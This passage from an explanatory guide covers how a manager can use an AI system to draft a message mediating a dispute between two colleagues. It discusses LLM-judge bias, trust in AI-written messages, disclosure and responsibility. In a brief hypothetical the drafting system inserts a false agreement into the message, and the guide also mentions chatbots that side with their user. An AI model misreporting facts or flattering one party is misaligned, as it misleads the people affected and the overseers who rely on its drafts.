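The manager can avoid some of these effects by replacing the names with "Colleague A" and "Colleague B", and each "he" or "she" with "they", before the system drafts anything. This removes the most obvious cues. Drafting from the corrected list of facts also helps, though bias could still enter earlier, when the system turns the two accounts into that list.

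### Using a model as the judge

Comparing drafts takes time, so a company that has run hundreds of swaps may want another model to decide which drafts are one-sided. Researchers often use models this way, but recent studies give good reasons to check the results.

Many of these judges are themselves sensitive to order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models picked the better of two summaries, and reversing the order changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs. A judge that picked at random would change its choice in half of the pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 judges in several languages. They kept their verdict after a swap in 64.8% of comparisons on average, and they chose the longer text more often than people did.

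The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results. As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains, this stops position from favouring either text but also weakens any real preference the judge has. In that study, 55.4% of pairs had a different winner when the order was swapped. If a judge mostly follows position, averaging will often produce a tie, which a company could mistake for evidence that two drafts are equally fair.

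Models agree with people more on some questions about mediation than on others. Liu and colleagues found that a model and human raters put mediators' messages in the same broad band (low, medium or high) in 90% of cases, although people gave scores about half a point higher. Lee and colleagues' automatic method for ranking which of two mediations was more successful agreed with 72% of 93 human judgements. But those ratings concerned a mediator's skill and success, and a skilful message can still favour one side.

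Si and colleagues come closest to testing a judge of impartiality. Their model judge measured how punitive, sympathetic or blaming each reply was, and it agreed with the majority of three human readers in 76% to 83% of cases, depending on the measure. Replacing it with another company's model rarely changed which gender came off worse. These results are encouraging for a company looking for patterns across many drafts, but the judge is not reliable enough to approve a single message, since it could be wrong about one draft in five.

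Human readers can also misjudge impartiality. The impartiality scores in Tan's study, for example, were the opinions of people outside the dispute. If readers and models share a prejudice, they will agree and both be wrong. Törnberg adds that comparing a model's labels with a small human sample is unlikely to reveal bias triggered by names or dialect. A model judge might read Priya's quoted words as angry for the same reason the drafting model did.

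Asking a model judge narrow questions that a person can verify, such as "Which words assume that there was a noon deadline?", is safer than asking it for an impartiality score out of ten. The company should also test the judge with planted faults. It could add "late" or "Priya feels" to ten of 20 acceptable drafts, then count how many of these faults the judge finds and how often it objects to the ten unchanged drafts.

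### A review sheet for Priya and Tom

The manager has only one dispute and perhaps an hour, so they can't run a statistical test. They should instead look for faults serious enough to keep this message from being sent. The sheet below assumes that Priya and Tom are equals and have both corrected the list of facts. "The draft" is the third version from the previous section, with the changes suggested there.

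| Check | What the manager does | Do not send the draft if |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Compares every sentence with the corrected list | It adds a fact, or omits one that either colleague needs |
| Wording | Looks for words that judge someone or settle the disputed time | It calls the figures "late", or doubts only one person's memory |
| Reasons | Checks that both had the chance to explain what they did | It gives Tom's reason for the email and nobody has asked Priya for hers |
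| Repetition | Runs the same request three times in new conversations | The versions disagree about who did what, or only some of them criticise someone |
| Order | Reverses the two accounts in the list and runs it again | The change makes the draft kinder to either person |
| Names | Exchanges the names and pronouns, runs it again and changes them back | It excuses an act by one person and criticises the same act by the other |
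| Outside reader | Asks someone uninvolved, who sees only "A" and "B", whom the writer blames | The reader names someone and can point to the wording responsible |
| Own account | Shows each colleague the sentences that report what they said | Either says that a sentence misreports them |
| Options | Checks what the draft says about formal complaints, privacy and what happens next | It omits the right to complain, or promises something the manager cannot deliver |

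An outside reader may blame Tom because he named a colleague to a client. If the reader can point to nothing else, the draft can still go out.

The swaps should start from the corrected list, not from the finished message. If the manager pasted in the message and asked the system to exchange the names, it would probably return the same sentences with different names, and the manager would learn nothing about how it chose the wording.

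Suppose the original draft says that "Tom updated the client", while the version with exchanged names says that "Priya told the client that Tom was holding things up". Both sentences describe the same email, but the system described it more favourably when Tom was the sender. It would be better for the manager to write the message by hand from the list, which has only five points, than to keep generating drafts until a pair matches, because the system might still have chosen the facts or their order unevenly. The manager should then repeat every check except the three that require running the system again.

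If Priya says, while checking her sentences, that Tom has done this to her before, or that she agreed to take part only because she was afraid to refuse, the manager should stop both the drafting and the mediation.

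## Sending AI-drafted messages to colleagues

Once the draft has passed these checks, Priya and Tom will judge the manager as well as the wording. They may accept every sentence and still feel that a manager who cared about the problem would have written to them without AI.

### Trust in managers who write with AI

In 2025, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman showed 1,100 professionals emails from a manager, with the passages that AI had written or edited highlighted, according to USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*. Light editing did almost no harm, but when readers thought that AI had done most of the writing, they saw the manager as less caring, competent and trustworthy. They still found AI-assisted emails professional, as the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports, so AI could improve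 a message while lowering readers' opinion of its sender.

The emails in the study were congratulations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Study shows using AI in workplace emails can damage trust*. Readers might be more forgiving of Priya and Tom's manager, since a message about a quarrel is harder to write. But Cardon says that in his other research, employees judged AI use more harshly in messages that take emotional effort, such as performance reviews or expressions of sympathy. SciTechDaily's *How AI's Perfect Emails Can Backfire With Your Team* gives advice consistent with this: use AI for routine announcements and as little as possible for personal feedback. In the manager's message, the times and quotations are routine, while the invitation to talk is personal.

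Employees were also more lenient about their own use of AI. Cardon thinks they assume that they read their own emails through but that a manager did not take the time. If that is right, a manager can reduce the damage by including a detail that only someone who had paid attention would know. HR Dive notes that earlier studies found writing errors also lower trust in the sender, so writing without AI has its own risk.

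Suspecting that someone is using AI can have a different effect from their actual use of it. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. Some participants, chosen at random, could send "smart replies", short answers suggested by Google's software. Because access was random, the researchers could separate the effect of using the suggestions from differences between the people who use them and those who don't. When partners used more suggestions, participants rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But the more participants believed that a partner was using suggestions, the less cooperative they rated that partner.

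Participants were poor at guessing whether their partner used suggested replies, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use. They may have suspected software because they already found their partner cold, so the study does not show that suspicion caused the low ratings. Suggested replies also made up only 14.3% of the messages, a much smaller intervention than drafting a whole email.

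### AI-written apologies

Tom may decide to apologise, and a chatbot could write him a good apology in seconds. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to messages written with AI. They asked 280 people to imagine organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. Depending on the version, John thanked them, apologised, boasted or blamed them. ChatGPT wrote all of John's messages, but only some participants saw a label saying that AI had helped. Participants then rated John's warmth from one to seven.

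| John's message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem significantly less warm when he gave thanks or apologised, but made no significant difference when he boasted or blamed. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that readers treat the message as weaker evidence of what the sender is like, rather than counting AI use against the sender in general.

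They had tested this idea more directly in a first study with 119 people, who rated how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and then how likely a cold person would be. From these two ratings, the researchers calculated a score:

> evidence of warmth = rating for a warm person ÷ (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

If a reader gives the warm person eight and the cold person two, the score is 0.8. If both get six, the score is 0.5, and the reader has learned nothing from the message about which kind of person wrote it. The unlabelled apology averaged 0.75 and the labelled one 0.50, so the label removed all of the apology's value as evidence. The score for blame moved from 0.39 to 0.50, but the change was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.21). The conclusion is therefore better supported for apologies than for accusations.

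Participants were fairly kind about John's reasons for using AI. About half of their explanations were that he needed help finding the words, and only nine of 145 suggested that he didn't care about the other person. They still rated him as less competent when they saw the label.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 261 people in Japan. Participants read texts such as an encyclopedia entry, a letter of thanks and an apology meant to resolve a conflict, and rated the author. They then rated the author again after being told that AI had written or edited some percentage of the text. Ratings fell more when that percentage was higher. Trust and perceived caring fell most for personal letters, and people who knew more about AI minded less. One participant doubted that an apology was sincere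 after learning that AI had supposedly contributed 10% of it.

Participants who rate the same author twice, with an announcement in between, may guess that the researchers expect a change, so the drop could be smaller in ordinary life. In both studies, AI also wrote the unlabelled messages, so the results show how readers react when they learn about the AI, but not whether its apologies are worse than the ones people write themselves.

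An apology Tom wrote with AI would probably tell Priya little about whether he was sorry, if she knew how he had written it. A clumsy sentence of his own would probably tell her more. He could still use a chatbot to think through how the email affected her, as long as it does not just take his side. In the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, chatbots that did so made people less willing to repair a relationship. The manager's system should not write an apology for Tom to approve, because he might agree to it just to end the matter, without meaning it.

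### Whether to disclose the AI's help

Most recipients will not suspect AI unless someone mentions it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) found that people thought worse of a sender when they knew AI had generated the message. But when nobody mentioned AI, they judged senders of AI-written messages almost exactly as they judged people who had written their own. They showed no suspicion even though 46% of them had used AI tools for messages in the previous two weeks.

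In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann report thirteen experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. The people using AI included supervisors, subordinates and professors. Participants trusted people less if they disclosed their use of AI than if they did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Gentler wording did not prevent this. According to University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell further when somebody else revealed that they had used AI.

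A manager can reasonably argue for not disclosing that AI drafted a message. Managers have always sent letters that HR staff or lawyers drafted, usually without saying so. The facts about Thursday's figures are equally true whoever typed them, and a label could lead Priya and Tom to discount an accurate message or argue about the software instead of the email to the client. A disclosure rule would also be hardest on people who need help with writing, such as a manager working in a second language.

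The risk of exposure does not defeat this argument on its own. If trust were all that mattered, silence would be the better choice on average whenever

> chance of exposure < trust lost by disclosing ÷ trust lost by exposure

If being found out reduces trust twice as much as disclosing AI use does, a sender who stays silent loses less trust on average as long as the chance of being found out is below one half. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that people rarely become suspicious unless something prompts them to.

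The strongest argument for disclosure starts from what Priya and Tom need. The message describes their conduct and may end up in a file. If they know that an AI system drafted it, they know to look for the mistakes such systems make, such as reporting an agreement that nobody reached. A manager who stays silent to protect their own reputation also leaves Priya and Tom falsely believing that the manager chose every word about their dispute. Had they known, they might have objected to the use of AI or answered differently. An HR officer who drafts a letter, unlike an AI system, has a duty to the people in it and can explain the wording later.

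This is the better argument for a message about someone's conduct. It matters less for a meeting reminder, where failing to mention the AI wrongs nobody. In the invented dispute, the manager has already asked Priya and Tom whether they object to AI, and both have answered the system's questions. Leaving the AI's role out of the message would gain little trust and could look evasive. Bergen and Kraus, by contrast, told their research system to mention being an AI only if asked. That may be acceptable in a study whose participants have consented, but an employee should not have to think to ask.

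In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, from the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether this loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

### What happens over months

Most of these experiments recorded a reaction to a single message, but Priya and Tom may work together for years. Effects that develop over that time are harder to measure. So far, researchers have mostly asked employers about complaints, and the answers suggest that both sides are now using AI in these disputes.

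The law firm Littler (2026) surveyed nearly 500 executives, in-house lawyers and HR leaders across Europe in August and September. Nearly three-quarters reported a rise in AI-assisted complaints, and 94% were using AI in their own HR or employment law work, according to LawFuel's *AI Is Cutting Jobs And Is Now Helping Employees Sue Their Bosses* (2026). In Brightmine's survey of UK HR professionals, which The Global Recruiter reported in November, 71% said grievances were taking longer to resolve than two years earlier, and a third said grievances had become less clear. A year before, Irwin Mitchell's *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints* (2025) reported that 52% of 200 HR professionals polled found AI-drafted grievances harder to resolve.

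These are all employers' impressions, and an HR officer who suspects that an employee used AI may be wrong. Littler and Irwin Mitchell are law firms that advise employers on such complaints. The surveys are reasonable evidence that more employees are using AI in this way, but they cannot show that AI makes disputes more frequent or more bitter. A wave of redundancies, for example, could also lead to more grievances and longer ones.

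One HR professional told Brightmine that their organisation was "fighting fire with fire" by using AI to analyse complaints. Mason warns that an employee who spots AI in the reply may conclude that the organisation does not care, which would fit the experiments on trust. In the invented dispute, Priya's chatbot might turn "I was embarrassed" into two pages about reputational damage, and the manager's system might produce a page about procedure in reply, so nobody would have responded to her embarrassment. But 48.3% of the HR professionals in the survey thought AI could help employees who are unsure how to raise a concern, and Priya might have said nothing without it.

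Colleagues may also stop talking to each other directly. Clyde & Co's *Grievances written using AI* (2026) warns that employees who rely on AI to answer their employer may become reluctant to meet in person. This is conjecture, though two-thirds of the HR professionals in Brightmine's survey said that employees tend to raise a formal grievance before trying an informal conversation. Many also doubted that line managers could handle such a conversation, so employees may be avoiding it for that reason rather than because of AI. Cardon expects instead that suspicion of AI text will make people want more conversations in person. Both could happen, with confident employees asking to meet and anxious ones keeping to writing.

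A third worry is that everyone's messages will become equally polite and hide what people feel. Hohenstein and colleagues asked whether AI suggestions might make people's language more uniform over time, but they did not test this. They measured a short-term effect in a second experiment with 291 pairs. Conversations were more negative when the software offered negative replies than when it offered positive ones, and the difference came from the suggestions that people sent. A tool's tone can therefore affect the tone of a conversation. If Priya and Tom both passed every email through a system set to "friendly and professional", Tom might not realise that she was still angry until she asked to change teams. It is also plausible that the calmer emails would help them get over it.

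### Who answers for a harmful message

Suppose the system adds the sentence "Priya has agreed to confirm all deadlines in writing" to the final message, although she has not agreed to this. The manager misses the sentence, and Tom now quotes it to Priya whenever she sends something late.

The manager should be the first to answer for the message, as the one person who had the corrected list, could have compared the message with it, and decided to press send. The manager might blame the software, though, and Priya might accept that excuse. In an experiment by Hohenstein and Jung (2020), when conversations with AI-suggested replies went badly, people assigned the AI some of the blame they would otherwise have given their partner. Khadpe and colleagues see a benefit in this, since the AI can absorb some of the damage when a conversation goes wrong. That could spare two people a pointless quarrel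 over a clumsy phrase, but it would also excuse the manager for sending a false statement about Priya.

The employer is also responsible for the message, because the manager wrote as its representative. Employers are generally legally liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, although an inaccurate email often breaks no law. The employer bears more of the responsibility if it told managers to use the system but gave them no time or training to check the drafts. If a system sends messages that no person reads first, there is no human sender, and the employer should be as responsible for them as if it had written them.

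The developer should answer for faults that a careful user could not have found, for example if its product carried Priya's private remarks into a separate conversation with Tom, or if it advertised tests for bias that it had never run. An employee usually has no contract with the developer and cannot inspect the software, so Priya should be able to take her complaint to her employer, which can then pursue the supplier. She should not have to work out whether the manager, the instructions or the model caused the mistake before anyone will correct it.

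None of this covers messages that the two colleagues write with their own chatbots. If Tom sends his chatbot's paragraph accusing Priya of negligence, he has made that accusation himself.

### Contesting and correcting the message

A party who objects to the message needs to know whom to tell and what will happen next. Priya should be able to point to the sentence, say what is wrong with it and get an answer within a few days. The manager should keep the corrected list, the instructions to the system and the draft until the deletion date given to the two colleagues, so that the manager can find out where the sentence came from.

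If the sentence is false, the correction should go to everyone who received the original, including anyone to whom Tom forwarded it. It should be as plain as the mistake:

> My message on Friday said that Priya had agreed to confirm all deadlines in writing. She had not agreed to this. I should have noticed the mistake before sending the message, and I am sorry.

This apology needs to be the manager's own, for the same reasons as Tom's. If the original is kept on file, the manager should attach the correction to it so that later readers don't see only the false version. Quietly replacing the original would be worse, because Tom would still have the old text and Priya could not prove that anyone had corrected it.

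Tom may say that the message is accurate but that its emphasis makes him look spiteful. The manager can offer to send Priya a short statement in Tom's words, or explain why the wording should stay, but should not keep rewriting until nobody objects. If either colleague thinks the manager is the problem, someone else, such as Amira in HR, has to decide. In the EU and the UK, data protection law also generally lets employees ask for a copy of the personal data their employer holds about them and have factual errors corrected. This process is slow, but it does not depend on the manager's goodwill.

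### Sending the message to Priya and Tom

The manager should keep the third draft's account of the facts, with the reason that Priya added for the timing of her figures if she wanted to include one. The system can draft that part because both colleagues have corrected its contents. The manager should write the rest without AI, starting with something like this:

> Priya and Tom, thank you for answering my questions and correcting the list. I have set out below where you agree and where you don't.

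After the closing question, "What would each of you like to happen now?", the manager could add:

> I used an AI system to draft the summary from the list you both corrected. I have checked it and I am responsible for what it says. If anything is wrong, tell me by Wednesday and I will send you both a correction. You can reply to me alone. Either of you can still make a formal complaint, and Amira in HR can explain how. If you are both willing, I would like the three of us to talk for half an hour on Thursday.

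Saying "I have checked it" may not win back any trust, since a similar assurance did not in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. The message should still say it, because Priya and Tom need to know who is responsible. The manager should sign with their own name, not "the HR team", and send the message to both colleagues at once, with no one else copied in. They should send it when they are free to take a call, not late on a Friday.

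If Priya replies with several pages that a chatbot has plainly written, the manager should ring her and ask which part matters most, rather than send several pages back. Irwin Mitchell advises employers to meet face to face to find the underlying issue, and not to dismiss a complaint because they suspect AI wrote it. Priya may have used the chatbot because she finds such conversations hard, so she should be free to reply in a few lines of her own instead of talking.

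On Thursday, the manager should ask each of them the closing question and let them answer each other. Tom can apologise there in his own words if he wants to, but the manager should not ask him to. The two may agree on how to confirm times in future and whether one of them should write to the client again. They should word any such email together, because another message about Priya that she had not seen could restart the quarrel.

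The manager should speak to each of them again after their next shared deadline and ask both whether they agreed on the time directly with each other, whether the client has written to Priya, and whether there is anything they are still avoiding saying. If they now communicate only through the manager or in careful, impersonal emails, the manager should offer them a trained mediator.
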